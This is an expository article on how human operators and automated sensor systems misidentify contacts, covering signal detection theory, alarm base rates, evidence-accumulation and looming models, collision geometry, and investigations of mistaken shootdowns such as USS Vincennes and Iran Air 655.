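# How Human Supervisors and Automated Systems Misread Sensor Data and Close-Range Contacts

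## Sensors, contacts and supervisors

Air-defence crews, ships' officers, pilots and the drivers of partly automated cars all depend on sensors to detect what is around them. Many now supervise a machine that interprets the sensor data first, and both the people and the machines sometimes misread it. In 1988 the crew of a US cruiser mistook a climbing airliner, Iran Air 655, for an attacking fighter and shot it down. In 2018 an automated test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman whom its software never recognised as a pedestrian. The equipment was very different, but the task was similar. A person or a program had to work out what a sensor had detected, and where it was going, before it came too close.

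### From first echo to decision

Suppose an air-defence battery's radar receives a faint echo. So far the crew has only a contact, meaning an object that a sensor or lookout has detected but that may not have been identified. Even detection involves judgement, because waves, rain, birds and other transmitters also produce echoes or noise. The designers must therefore set a decision threshold, which is how much evidence the system requires before it reports anything. Raising the threshold reduces false reports but makes the system miss more real aircraft, a trade-off that signal detection theory treats formally.

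The computer then compares the echo with the ones that follow. If a single moving object could have produced them all, it joins them into a track, the record it keeps of one contact's position and motion over time. When two aircraft cross paths, the computer may attach the history of one to the other. It may also create a track for an object that does not exist, as happened in Iraq in 2003 with Patriot, the US Army's air and missile defence system. Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist with long experience working on Patriot, recounts in *Patriot Wars* that radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track, and the interceptor fired at it hit a US Navy F-18.

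The next step, classification, is deciding what kind of thing the contact is, such as an aircraft, a vessel or a pedestrian. Identification is deciding which particular thing it is, or whether it is friendly, hostile or neutral. Either can fail without the other. In the same war, Patriot classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes on radar transmitters, and the crew fired in self-defence. The crew of the US cruiser in 1988 knew that their contact was an aircraft but misidentified it.

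The crew must also predict what the contact will do. The simplest method is to assume it will hold its present course, which fails as soon as the contact turns. Prediction also fails when the observer misidentifies the contact. A watch officer who mistakes a tanker for a lit quay will expect it to stay where it is. Finally, the crew must act, which may mean firing, turning, braking or waiting. The action is not always final. According to Hawley, a Patriot operator can still abort a missile in flight, so the crew has a few more seconds to discover a mistake.

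This sequence can produce four errors. A missed contact is a real object that no person or system reports in time to matter. A false alarm is a report of an object or a danger that does not exist. A wrong identity is a real object that a person or system has classified or identified as something else. A wrong prediction of motion is a mistake about where a contact is going or when it will get there, and it can happen even when everyone has identified the contact correctly. The terms overlap somewhat. A crew that mistakes an airliner for a fighter and warns of an attack has also raised a false alarm, but "wrong identity" is more informative because the sensor did detect an aircraft and the error was in the interpretation.

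### What each sensor measures

A label such as "hostile" or "pedestrian" on a screen is an inference from simpler sensor measurements, although it looks like a reading.

Radar sends out radio pulses and measures distance by timing the echoes. An echo from 10 km away returns after about 67 microseconds. The direction of the beam gives the bearing, and many radars also use the shift in the echo's frequency to measure how fast the object is approaching or receding. The strength of an echo is a poor guide to size, because shape, material and angle all affect it. A ship's navigation radar does not measure height. Radar calculates course from several echoes in a row, so the displayed course lags when the object turns.

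Lidar works in a similar way with laser light. Its beams are narrow enough to trace a rough outline as a cloud of points, each with a distance and a direction. Software must still group the points into objects and classify each object. Fog, spray and dark surfaces weaken the return.

A camera records brightness and colour in each direction, so it picks up lettering, lamps and clothing, which radar does not. A single camera does not measure distance, so software has to infer it from apparent size, perspective or changes between frames. Darkness or glare can make the image unusable.

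Identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment sends a radio query, and a friendly or civil aircraft's transponder replies with a code. The equipment measures only the reply. An aircraft that doesn't reply may be an enemy, or it may be a friendly aircraft whose transponder is broken or has the wrong settings. IFF can therefore help show that an aircraft is friendly, but concluding that it is hostile always requires other evidence.

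Ships use transponders in the Automatic Identification System (AIS) to broadcast their name, position, course and speed. Some of this data comes from the ship's own satellite receiver and the crew types in the rest, so what other ships receive may be out of date or false. Small boats without a transponder and warships that have switched theirs off do not appear on AIS.

The human eye has comparable gaps. According to *Pilots’ Role in Collision Avoidance* (2022), an advisory circular from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, the eye has a field of view of nearly 200 degrees but can focus on and classify an object in only about 10 to 15 degrees of it. An aircraft on a collision course also seems motionless in the windscreen before suddenly appearing to grow, so a smear on the glass can hide it until it is too late to avoid a collision.

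Combining sensors helps because a camera image may resolve an ambiguity in the radar data. But a person or program must first decide whether the radar contact and the shape in the image are the same object, and that inference can also be wrong.

### The supervisor's position

A supervisor is a person who monitors an automated system and is expected to step in when it errs. How much the supervisor can do varies between systems. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) reproduces a ten-step scale by the engineer Thomas Sheridan that runs from a computer that offers no help to one that ignores the operator. Levels 5 and 6 matter most for air defence. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if the operator approves. At level 6, it goes ahead unless the operator vetoes the suggestion within a limited time.

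An operator who does nothing, whether asleep, confused or slow, prevents the shot at level 5 and allows it at level 6. Patriot has both kinds of mode. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if the operator authorises it, and in automatic mode it fires unless the operator stops it. Military writers describe the operator as "in the loop" in the first mode and "on the loop" in the second.

The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons uses different terms. It distinguishes semi-autonomous systems, which engage only targets that an operator has selected, from operator-supervised systems and from autonomous systems, which select and engage targets without further intervention. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* matches the semi-autonomous class roughly to "in the loop" and the operator-supervised class to "on the loop". US policy requires neither.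 Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, points out that officials and commentators often cite a US policy requirement for a human in the loop, but no such requirement exists. The Department of Defense asks that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase with no agreed definition. By July 2026 the White House had ordered that the directive be reviewed and updated within 90 days.

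A system's engineering does not determine how much control its operator has either. Just Security describes Anduril's Altius drone, which the company has marketed as having an operator on the loop. But in a 2023 interview, Anduril's chief executive said that the operator still makes the final call on each target, which puts that operator in the loop. Conversely, Hawley argues that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated, whatever the manual prescribes, because the crew has no basis for overruling it.

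A supervisor has a more limited role in a car. When a driver-assistance system steers and brakes on a motorway, the driver watching it does not approve its actions and has no veto window. The driver intervenes through a take-over, in which control passes from the system to the person, either on request or on the person's own initiative. An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task while engaged. A car with an ADS may have a safety driver in the seat or nobody at all.

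Hawley and colleagues repeat the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's point that designers automate a task because they presume the machine will do it better than a person, and then ask a person to check that the machine is doing it properly. That person has to know what correct behaviour looks like, but gets less practice at the task than operators used to get. After the 2003 shootings, a US general described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

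### Awareness, complacency and bias

The researcher Mica Endsley defines situation awareness as perceiving what is present, understanding what it means and projecting what it will do next. Accident investigators use her definition. In *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, her 2026 testimony to Congress as head of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), Homendy applies it to the tower controller on duty when a helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington in January 2025. The controller knew about both aircraft. The NTSB thinks he probably expected the helicopter crew to keep clear of the airliner because they had reported it in sight. On that account, the failure was mainly in his projection of what the helicopter would do.

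Saying that an operator lost situation awareness only restates the error. The cause, such as workload, fatigue or a misleading display, still needs separate evidence. The NTSB looked for causes and concluded that combining two control positions had increased the controller's workload and harmed his performance.

Automation complacency is checking an automated system less than its reliability warrants. A person who seldom checks a system that seldom fails may be dividing attention sensibly. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experimental literature, reports that complacency appears when an operator has several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. Complacency is therefore partly a matter of where people look, so it is misleading to call it laziness.

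Automation bias is following a wrong automated cue, or missing an event because no cue was given, despite contrary evidence. Researchers differ on how to distinguish it from complacency. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, connect bias with wrong advice and complacency with missing advice. Under the broader definition given first, an alarm that fails to sound can involve both, because complacency concerns how much the person checked and bias concerns what the person concluded or overlooked. A crew member who never looks at the raw radar picture is complacent even on a day when nothing goes wrong, but bias shows only when the machine errs.

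### Forty seconds and three seconds

All of this has to happen in limited time. Time to collision is the distance to an object divided by the speed at which the gap closes, so a contact 10 km away and closing at 250 m/s is 40 seconds from collision.

The FAA circular estimates that a pilot who meets another aircraft on a collision course needs 12.5 seconds from first sight until his or her own aircraft begins to manoeuvre. The pilot consults nobody in that time, but an air-defence supervisor usually should, so the time budget below adds two radio calls to the FAA's values, at an assumed 10 seconds each.

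| Step | Seconds used | Seconds left | Distance left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact appears | 0 | 40.0 | 10.0 km |
| See it and recognise an aircraft | 1.1 | 38.9 | 9.7 km |
| Realise that it is on a collision course | 5.0 | 33.9 | 8.5 km |
| Consult by radio, twice | 20.0 | 13.9 | 3.5 km |
| Decide | 4.0 | 9.9 | 2.5 km |
| Move a hand and wait for the machine to respond | 2.4 | 7.5 | 1.9 km |

The remaining 7.5 seconds must cover the flight of any missile. Consultation takes more time than everything else combined, so it is the obvious step to drop, but it is also the step most likely to reveal a misidentified contact.

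The table makes the supervisor's task look easier than it is, because it starts timing only when somebody looks. Homendy cites a 2021 study of expert tower controllers whose average times to detect abnormal events ranged from 14 to 204 seconds. Fourteen seconds would already exceed the time available, and in 204 seconds the contact would have flown 51 km. The comparison between controllers scanning a whole airfield and radar operators watching for one threat is rough, but it suggests why an early alert is so valuable. According to the FAA circular, the NTSB found that cockpit traffic alerts would have given 30 to 39 seconds' warning before a 2019 collision in Alaska.

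A car closing at 20 m/s (72 km/h) on an obstacle 60 m ahead will hit it in 3 seconds unless it brakes. The driver has less time than that to react, because the car needs room to stop. With hard braking at 7 m/s², the stopping distance is v²/2a, or 20²/14, about 29 m. That leaves 31 m to cover at full speed, so the brakes must engage within about 1.6 seconds. The FAA allows 1 to 2 seconds just for the eyes to refocus from a dark instrument panel to a distant object, and a driver looking up from a screen faces much the same change of focus. A driver supervising an automated system must also notice that the car is not braking by itself. There is no time to consult anyone, and waiting to see whether the automation will react may use up the time left to brake.

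### Kinds of evidence

Several kinds of evidence bear on these errors. Theory can show which mistakes follow from the signals and the geometry, however careful the observer is. Accident investigations reconstruct what a crew saw and did, sometimes second by second, but they start from cases that went wrong, so they cannot show how often the same judgement turns out well. Controlled experiments can vary fatigue, surprise or time pressure one at a time, but the participants are usually volunteers in a simulator who know that nobody will be hurt. Regulators' crash reports, recalls and fleet data count events on real roads, though the number of encounters that passed without incident is often uncertain. Tests of machine perception can show a detector the same scene repeatedly while changing only the light, the weather or the object. They are better at locating the detector's failures than at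 predicting how often it will meet such scenes in traffic.

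## What theory predicts about misreading

### Hits, misses and false alarms

Signal detection theory, which grew out of radar research in the 1940s and 1950s, quantifies the trade-off between missed threats and false alarms. *Beyond detection rate*, a paper on sustained attention, describes a simple version in which the observer reduces everything the sensors show to one number, the strength of the evidence for a threat. Threats tend to produce higher values than harmless contacts, but the values for each vary along a bell curve, and the two curves overlap. The observer reports a threat whenever the evidence exceeds a decision threshold. A threat above the threshold is a hit, and one below it is a miss. A harmless contact above the threshold is a false alarm, and one below it is a correct rejection.

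Sensitivity is the distance between the two curves in standard deviations:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. An operator who catches 84% of threats and raises a false alarm on 16% of harmless contacts has a d′ of 1 − (−1) = 2. A second operator who catches 50% of threats and raises a false alarm on 2.3% of harmless contacts also has a d′ of 2. The second operator looks worse to anyone who counts only missed threats. Yet both separate threats from harmless contacts equally well and differ only in where they set the threshold.

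The best threshold depends on the base rate and on what each error costs. Suppose that a share p of all contacts are threats, that a miss costs C(miss) and a false alarm C(false), and that correct answers cost nothing. The observer keeps the expected cost lowest by reporting a threat when the evidence is at least β times as likely to have come from a threat as from a harmless contact, where

β = [(1 − p) / p] × [C(false) / C(miss)]

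If the two curves have the same width, this puts the threshold (ln β)/d′ standard deviations above the midpoint between them. The best threshold is therefore higher when threats are rare and lower when misses do serious harm. Because the offset is divided by d′, the observer's expectations and fears barely move the best threshold from the midpoint when the data are good, but largely determine the answer when the data are poor.

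### Why fear of attack produces false alarms

In *The smoke detector principle*, Nesse (2018) applies this reasoning to evolved defences such as panic. An animal hears a noise that may be a lion. Fleeing uses 100 calories, and staying loses the animal the equivalent of 10,000 if the lion is real, so fleeing is the better choice whenever the chance of a lion is above 1%. Nesse concludes that 99% of such flights will be false alarms. That figure applies only to noises at the 1% threshold, and the share over all flights is lower because some noises are much more likely to be a lion. Even so, a well-adjusted defence will produce many false alarms if responding uses few resources and a miss is catastrophic.

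Fear of attack changes both parts of the formula for β. The crew believes threats are more common and gives more weight to a miss, which could mean losing the ship. The table shows the effect for an observer with a d′ of 3 who always chooses the best threshold for their beliefs. In each row, one contact in 1,000 is actually a threat.

| What the observer believes | Threats caught | False alarms per 1,000 contacts | Alarms that are real |
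|---|---|---|---|
| Both errors cost the same | 21% | 0.07 | 75% |
| A miss costs 100 times as much | 77% | 12 | 6% |
| A miss costs 100 times as much, and threats are ten times as common as they are | 93% | 67 | 1.4% |

The observer's sensitivity is the same in every row. Fear alone multiplies false alarms by about 900 and raises the share of real threats caught from about a fifth to more than nine-tenths. The behavior in the last row may still be rational. If a crew has just come under fire, threats may be ten times as common as usual, and about 12% of its alarms would then be real.

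Nesse's argument, however, covers only responses that do little harm when they are mistaken. Shooting down an airliner kills hundreds of people, so C(false) is enormous and β rises again. The formula gives a low threshold for a radio challenge or a turn away and a much higher one for firing. A crew that has no time to challenge or turn away may apply the low threshold to firing.

### A 99% detector that is usually wrong

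Suppose a detector has a 99% hit rate and a 1% false-alarm rate, and one contact in 1,000 is a real threat. Among 100,000 contacts there are 100 threats, of which the detector catches 99. There are also 99,900 harmless contacts, and 1% of them, or 999, set off the alarm. Only 99 of the 1,098 alarms, or about 9%, are real.

This detector has a d′ of 4.65, far higher than that of the observer in the table above. A supervisor who knows only that it is "99% accurate" may still assume that each alarm is 99% likely to be real. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1% for half of the alarms to be real at the same hit rate.

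*Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* shows analytically that even a sensitive car collision-warning system with a low false-alarm rate will give mostly false warnings, because collisions are so rare. Designers can raise the threshold to reduce false warnings, but this delays the warning. Jones, in *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids*, points out that an earlier warning gives the driver more time but is more likely to be unnecessary. Some designers make the software confirm an object over several frames, which also delays the warning.

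Human observers tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, and frequent false alarms can make them trust the alarm less. But the 9% follows from arithmetic alone, so it would hold even for a supervisor who was never tired or distrustful.

### Deciding on less evidence

In simple signal detection theory the observer gets a single reading. On a real watch each radar sweep or glance adds some evidence, and the observer also has to decide when to stop looking. Evidence accumulation models describe this process. Bontje, van Waveren and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Move*, review their use in traffic, where most of them take some form of the equation

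dD = μ dt + σ dW

D is the evidence accumulated so far, μ is the average rate at which it changes, and σ dW is random noise. The observer decides when D reaches one of two boundaries, for example +a for "hostile" or −a for "harmless". Wider boundaries make decisions slower but more accurate. Modellers usually represent time pressure with narrower boundaries, or with boundaries that move closer together over time. They can represent prior expectation by starting D closer to one boundary, so the observer needs less evidence to reach it.

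Suppose the contact is harmless, and the evidence moves towards "harmless" at 1 unit per second with σ = 1. With boundaries at 1.5 units and no prior expectation, the observer takes 1.4 seconds on average to decide and wrongly calls the contact hostile 5% of the time. If time pressure halves the boundaries, the average decision takes 0.5 seconds and the error rate rises to 18%. The right-hand column below adds a head start of 0.5 units towards "hostile", equivalent to being 73% sure the contact is hostile before looking.

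| Harmless contacts called hostile | No expectation | 73% sure it is hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Boundaries at 1.5 units | 5% | 13% |
| Boundaries at 0.75 units | 18% | 59% |

The expectation is equally strong in both rows, but the head start covers only a third of the distance to "hostile" when the boundaries are wide and two-thirds when they are narrow. A hurried observer with moderate suspicion will therefore call most harmless contacts hostile, even though the evidence on average indicates that they are harmless.

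It is less clear how well such models describe people outside the laboratory. Bontje and colleagues found 28 publications that applied them to traffic. In several comparisons, accumulation models did better than models with a fixed delay or a fixed threshold on the momentary evidence, but they did not consistently beat other kinds. Results were also mixed on whether closing boundaries improve the fit, and most studies did not test the model on new data. The review excluded research centred on drivers taking over from automation, so its evidence for the models comes from people who were already in control.

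### How an approaching object grows

For a driver closing on a stationary car, much of the evidence is the growth of the car's image, which researchers call looming. An object of width W at distance D fills an angle of about W/D radians. If the gap closes at speed v, differentiating gives the rate of growth:

angle: θ ≈ W/D

rate of growth: dθ/dt ≈ Wv/D²

Dividing the first by the second gives D/v, the time to collision. An observer could in principle work out this time from the image alone, without knowing the object's size, distance or speed. According to Green's *Rear End Collisions*, a forensic consultant's guide, the astronomer Fred Hoyle noted this in his 1957 book *The Black Cloud*, and the psychologist David Lee applied it to driving in 1976. Researchers still dispute whether drivers use the ratio.

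Because the rate of growth is inversely proportional to the square of the distance, the growth is imperceptible for a long time and then quickly becomes obvious. The visual angle of a car 1.8 m wide, approached at 20 m/s, grows at 0.0009 rad/s when the car is 200 m away and at 0.0144 rad/s when it is 50 m away. Setting Wv/D² equal to the smallest rate a driver can perceive gives the distance at which the driver can first see the gap closing. With a threshold of 0.003 rad/s, this distance is √(1.8 × 20/0.003), or about 110 m, which is 5.5 seconds before impact.

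That threshold comes from experiments such as those in Hoffmann and Mortimer's *Scaling of Relative Velocity Between Vehicles* (1996), where people could judge how fast they were closing on a car only above about 0.003 rad/s. The value partly reflects the task, which required people to express speeds as ratios. Engineering students found this easier than members of the public did. Accident reconstructions have suggested a threshold about ten times higher. Mortimer, Hoffmann and Kiefer defend the lower value as the true limit of perception in *The Psychological and Accident Reconstruction "Thresholds" of Drivers' Detection of Relative Velocity* (2014). Green discounts both extremes and puts the threshold for normal drivers in good daylight at 0.004 to 0.008 rad/s.

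Markkula, Engström and colleagues (2016), in *A farewell to brake reaction times?*, instead studied when drivers brake, using recordings of 116 crashes and 241 near-crashes. Among drivers with their eyes on the road, few braked before the growth reached about 0.02 rad/s, and most braked within a second of that point. The next table applies these values to the same car, again with 29 m set aside for hard braking in the last column.

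| Rate of growth (rad/s) | Basis | Distance | Time to collision | Time left to start braking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | Judging speed in an experiment (Hoffmann and Mortimer) | 110 m | 5.5 s | 4.0 s |
| 0.004–0.008 | Estimate for normal drivers (Green) | 95–67 m | 4.7–3.4 s | 3.3–1.9 s |
| 0.02 | Braking in real emergencies (Markkula and colleagues) | 42 m | 2.1 s | 0.7 s |

The 5.5 seconds are therefore close to a best case. They apply to someone who is looking straight at the car and expects it to come closer. A driver who waits for 0.02 rad/s has almost no margin.

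The last row is also uncertain. Markkula and colleagues found that a time to collision of about 5 seconds fitted their recordings as well as a looming rate of 0.02 rad/s did. For a car 1.8 m wide, the two criteria coincide only at a gap of 18 m. In this example, the driver is 5 seconds away at 100 m, but looming does not reach 0.02 rad/s until 42 m. Green notes that the perceptual thresholds all come from car-following studies, and that nobody has measured looming for drivers who come upon a stopped vehicle at motorway speed.

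A fixed threshold may be the wrong idea. Markkula, Uludağ and colleagues (2021), in *Accumulation of continuously time-varying sensory evidence constrains neural and behavioral responses*, showed 22 people an image of a car that began to grow as if the car were braking 20 m or 40 m ahead, and asked them to press a key when it came closer. People responded at a lower growth rate when that rate rose more slowly. A fixed threshold predicted responses that were too early in the fast cases and too late in the slow ones. A model that accumulated the growth over time fitted better than a noisy threshold for all but one participant. The question is still open, because a driver model in *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (2025) matched human braking behind another vehicle only when it included a looming threshold. That test compared the model with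 and without the threshold, so it does not show that a threshold works better than accumulation.

In an accumulation model, expectations can also affect when drivers brake. In the 2016 recordings, some of the drivers who braked very late were behind a vehicle that had signalled to leave the motorway and then stopped in the lane. Markkula and colleagues, who call this observation anecdotal, suggest that the indicator counted as evidence against braking and offset the evidence from the vehicle's growing image.

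Drivers also cannot tell from looming how fast the other vehicle is moving. Green points out that a driver at 60 mph behind a vehicle doing 20 mph sees its image grow at the same rate as a driver at 40 mph approaching a stopped one. Green describes a driver who saw a stopped tanker lorry 12 seconds before hitting it and thought it was moving at normal speed. The driver noticed a problem four or five seconds before impact, when the lorry's image was growing at about 0.004 rad/s. The timing fits the geometry, though it comes from one man's recollection after a crash.

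The same formula also predicts late detection at sea and in the air, though applying a car driver's threshold there is an extrapolation. A light aircraft with an 11 m wingspan, closing at 100 m/s, would not visibly grow until about 6 seconds before impact, less than half the 12.5 seconds that the FAA allows for a pilot to respond. A ship 30 m wide, closing at 10 m/s, would not visibly grow until it was about 320 m away, far too close for a tanker to stop.

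### Why a collision course looks like standing still

The FAA circular warns that an aircraft on a collision course seems motionless, and geometry explains why. Let the vectors **r** and **w** be an approaching object's position and velocity relative to the observer. If the two will collide after a time T and neither changes course or speed, then **w** must equal −**r**/T. After t seconds the relative position is **r**(1 − t/T). This vector gets shorter but always points the same way, so the object keeps a constant bearing. It will seem to stand still if the observer does not turn.

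An object that will miss drifts sideways, but slowly at first. If it will pass at a distance m, its bearing changes at a rate of mv/D², where v is now the relative speed. This is the looming formula with the miss distance in place of the width. A ship 5 km away that approaches at 10 m/s and will pass 500 m off changes its bearing by only 0.7 degrees per minute. An officer who glances at the ship will not be able to tell this drift from a collision course, so navigators take repeated compass bearings.

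The direction of the drift also shows which vessel will reach the crossing first. *Generalized Regressive Motion* (2015) analyses two points moving at constant velocity on crossing paths. To an observer on the point that will arrive second, the other appears to drift towards the observer's own bow. To an observer on the point that will arrive first, it appears to drift towards the observer's own stern. If the two will arrive together, there is no drift and they collide. The rule is less safe at close quarters, because a large ship is not a point and its bow can hit an observer who sees its bridge drifting clear.

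A radar computer replaces this judgement with a calculation of the closest approach:

time of closest approach: t = −(**r** · **w**)/|**w**|²

distance at closest approach: d = |**r** + **w**t|

A negative t means that the closest approach has already happened. Suppose a ship is heading north at 8 m/s, and a tanker 3 km to the east and 4 km to the north is heading west at 6 m/s. The tanker's velocity relative to the ship is 6 m/s west and 8 m/s south, so t is 500 seconds and d is zero, which means the ships will collide.

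Now suppose the radar measures the tanker's speed as 5 m/s. The formula gives a pass at about 420 m, so an error of 1 m/s, or two knots, makes a collision look like a near miss. If the officer mistakes the tanker's lights for a quay, they assume its speed is zero and expect to pass it at 3 km. The arithmetic is correct in that case, and every measurement may be correct too.

### Checking a machine with its own data

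In principle, a second opinion helps a great deal with all of this. A person could check each alarm from the detector that was right in 9% of its alarms. If the person also has a 99% hit rate and a 1% false-alarm rate, and makes errors independently of the machine, both will mistake only one harmless contact in 10,000 for a threat, and 91% of the contacts that both call threats will be real ones.

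The calculation depends entirely on independence. If the radar has joined two aircraft into one track, the person looking at the display sees the same false track that misled the software. Let s be the share of the machine's false alarms that come from faulty data which would also mislead the person. The chance that a harmless contact fools both is then

0.01 × [s + (1 − s) × 0.01]

If s is 10%, the share of jointly confirmed threats that are real drops from 91% to about 47%. If s is 50%, it drops to about 16%, not much better than the machine's 9% alone. More careful checking hardly helps, because even a person who made no errors of their own would still accept every false alarm that came from the shared fault.

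A person who sees only the machine's label cannot add any sensitivity either, because the label contains no more information about the contact than the machine had when it chose it. The person can only accept more or fewer of the labels, which amounts to setting a second threshold. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences*, a paper on imperfect automation, cites a 1985 analysis by Sorkin and Woods in which a person and a machine together could outperform the person alone only when the machine's false-alarm rate was fairly low. However, lowering the false-alarm rate does not remove correlated errors if the remaining false alarms come from the shared data.

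A person who reads "hostile" on the screen before looking at the track starts with an expectation, as in the accumulation example above, and is then more likely to agree with the machine even if the raw data are sound. A check is more useful when the person forms a judgement before seeing the label and has a source that the machine lacks, such as a radio reply, an airline timetable or a view out of the window.

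### What theory cannot settle

These formulas need inputs that are often unavailable. A crew that has never been attacked cannot estimate the base rate of attacks from experience, and no calculation can settle how much danger to a warship's crew justifies a given risk to an airliner. Even when a best threshold exists, people may not find it. *Dubious decision evidence and criterion flexibility in recognition memory* describes a model in which people set poor thresholds because they misjudge the base rate, the consequences of right and wrong decisions, or how closely targets resemble other items. All of these are hard to judge in air defence.

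Theory also cannot determine what fatigue or surprise does to an observer. A tired operator who misses more contacts may have become less sensitive or may have raised the threshold for reporting one, and the remedies differ. Recording false alarms as well as misses can separate the two explanations. Response times are harder to interpret. Bontje and colleagues note that when a model has only one possible response, such as braking, moving the starting point has the same effect as moving the boundary. A late response could therefore reflect either low expectation or high caution, and to tell them apart an experiment has to vary one while holding the other constant. The value of the human check depends on the proportion of errors that person and machine have in common, which has to be measured for each system.

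## Investigations of aircraft shot down by mistake

Theory predicts that a hurried and frightened crew will identify some harmless aircraft as hostile. To try to find out what led to particular shootdowns, military investigators have examined data tapes, radio recordings and the crews' testimony. The table compares five shootdowns. Official inquiries have reported on the causes of the first four, but most of the detail about the fifth, in Kuwait, comes from unnamed sources.

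| Case | What the sensors recorded | What the crew believed | Time available | Checks that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655, 1988 | A climbing aircraft using a transponder mode common to airliners | A fighter descending to attack | 3 min 40 s from the captain's first warning; 20–30 s from the first report of a descent | Radio warnings; a second look at the height |
| Patriot and a British Tornado, 2003 | A fast contact that gave no IFF reply | A missile homing on the battery's radar | About one minute | IFF; contact with headquarters |
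| Patriot and a US Navy F/A-18, 2003 | A false track from radar interference | A ballistic missile | By one account, none once the launchers were ready | The operators' veto |
| USS Gettysburg and two F/A-18s, 2024 | Two contacts without a friendly label | Anti-ship cruise missiles | Two launches within about a minute | Data link, IFF, the count of aircraft still flying |
| Three F-15Es over Kuwait, 2026 | Reportedly, jets approaching on radar | Reportedly, enemy aircraft | Unknown | Still unclear |

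### USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655

In 1988 US warships were escorting tankers through the Persian Gulf during the Iran-Iraq War. On the morning of 3 July the cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air 655, an Airbus bound for Dubai, took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield used by both airliners and Iranian fighters. The flight was 27 minutes late and its route led towards the ship. The cruiser's radar detected it almost at once, 47 nautical miles (87 km) away. Seven minutes later two missiles hit the airliner and killed some 290 people.

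The fullest account is the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), known as the Fogarty report after the rear admiral who led the inquiry. His team's tapes from Aegis, the combat system that links the ship's radar, computers and missiles, show that the airliner climbed steadily from take-off until the missiles struck and never left its airway. Its transponder sent only code 6760 in Mode III, which both civil and military aircraft use. The ship's crew therefore had accurate sensor data, unlike the missile battery that shot down Flight PS752 near Tehran in 2020. Even so, several crew members believed that an Iranian F-14 was diving towards the ship.

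The F-14 label probably began with a real signal from another aircraft. About three minutes after take-off, the identification operator saw a reply in Mode II, a military mode, with a code that US intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s. His equipment accepted replies only from a set distance, and this "range gate" did not follow a moving contact. Fogarty concluded that the operator had left the gate near Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew away. A military aircraft on the ground could have answered the query, and unusual atmospheric conditions that day could have carried its reply to the ship. The main computer never attached the Mode II code to the airliner's track, but the operator announced a possible F-14, and a colleague typed that label onto the large screens.

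The supposed descent is harder to explain. The next table compares the heights on the tapes with those crew members later recalled.

| Distance from the ship (nautical miles) | Height on the tapes | Height an operator recalled |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 8,400 ft | 12,000 ft |
| 22 | 9,200 ft | 10,300 ft |
| 15 | 11,000 ft | 7,700 ft |
| 10 | 12,950 ft | 7,800 ft |
| 8 (missile impact) | 13,500 ft | 7,000 ft |

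At least three people remembered a height of 7,800 feet from before or during the launch. Fogarty traced one of these memories to 33 seconds after impact, when the airliner was falling through that height. The operator had probably seen a real reading after the shot and later remembered it as coming before.

The false memories are only part of the explanation, because the captain heard reports of a descent before he fired. Fogarty judged that the captain received correct information until about 20 seconds before he turned the firing key. The tactical information coordinator, a petty officer calling out the contact's progress, then reported that its altitude was decreasing.

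### Explaining a descent that never happened

The tapes and the testimony differed so much that Fogarty asked for a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist, who arrived after the formal hearing had closed. They suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which a person who is convinced of what is happening unconsciously distorts new information to fit that belief. In their explanation, the coordinator accepted the F-14 label, expected an attack and interpreted the aircraft's climb as a dive. He also thought the officer in charge of air defence was weak and began to take the lead himself, so his reports carried more weight than they should have.

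Scenario fulfilment would explain why the error pointed towards an attack, and it fits the role of expectation in the accumulation models described earlier. But the specialists were reasoning backwards from a known mistake, and almost any misreading by a frightened crew would fit their explanation. The distortion also did not affect everything the crew reported. Recordings of the warnings to the airliner show that the crew broadcast heights of 4,000, 7,000, 9,000 and 10,000 feet as it approached. One of the men giving these warnings later said that the aircraft had started to descend between 25 and 20 miles, but over that stretch the ship was broadcasting 9,000 feet and then 10,000.

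A mix-up of track numbers is a more mechanical explanation. The Vincennes first labeled the airliner 4474, while the frigate USS Sides was tracking it as 4131. When the ships exchanged data over Link 11, a radio link for sharing tracks, the Vincennes's computer switched to 4131. Three minutes later HMS Manchester, a British destroyer, joined the link and used 4474 for a friendly strike aircraft more than 100 nautical miles away. Anyone on the Vincennes who entered the old number would then have read the speed and height of the wrong aircraft.

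Fogarty rejected a track mix-up on the link because no two aircraft had carried the number 4131 at once, but this does not rule out a person entering 4474. The tapes show that one operator on the Vincennes called up the strike aircraft to which 4474 had been reassigned. He viewed it for five seconds, between one and two minutes before the captain fired, when it was flying at 448 knots. The airliner never exceeded about 385 knots before the missiles hit, yet two operators recalled 445 or 450 knots, and the ship's message after the shooting gave 445. The similarity suggests that they may have read the strike aircraft's speed, though Fogarty did not draw the connection. However, the strike aircraft was above 11,000 feet when the operator looked, and the coordinator who reported the descent remembered noticing the change of number.

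Fogarty also raised the simpler possibility that the coordinator called out the distance and his listeners took it for the height, or that he confused the two on his own display. In the last minute, the distance fell from about 15 to 10 nautical miles while the height rose from about 11,000 to 13,000 feet, so distances called as "eleven, ten, nine" could have sounded like a dive. A recording might settle the matter, but the internal circuit that carried his reports is not on the list of circuits the ship taped.

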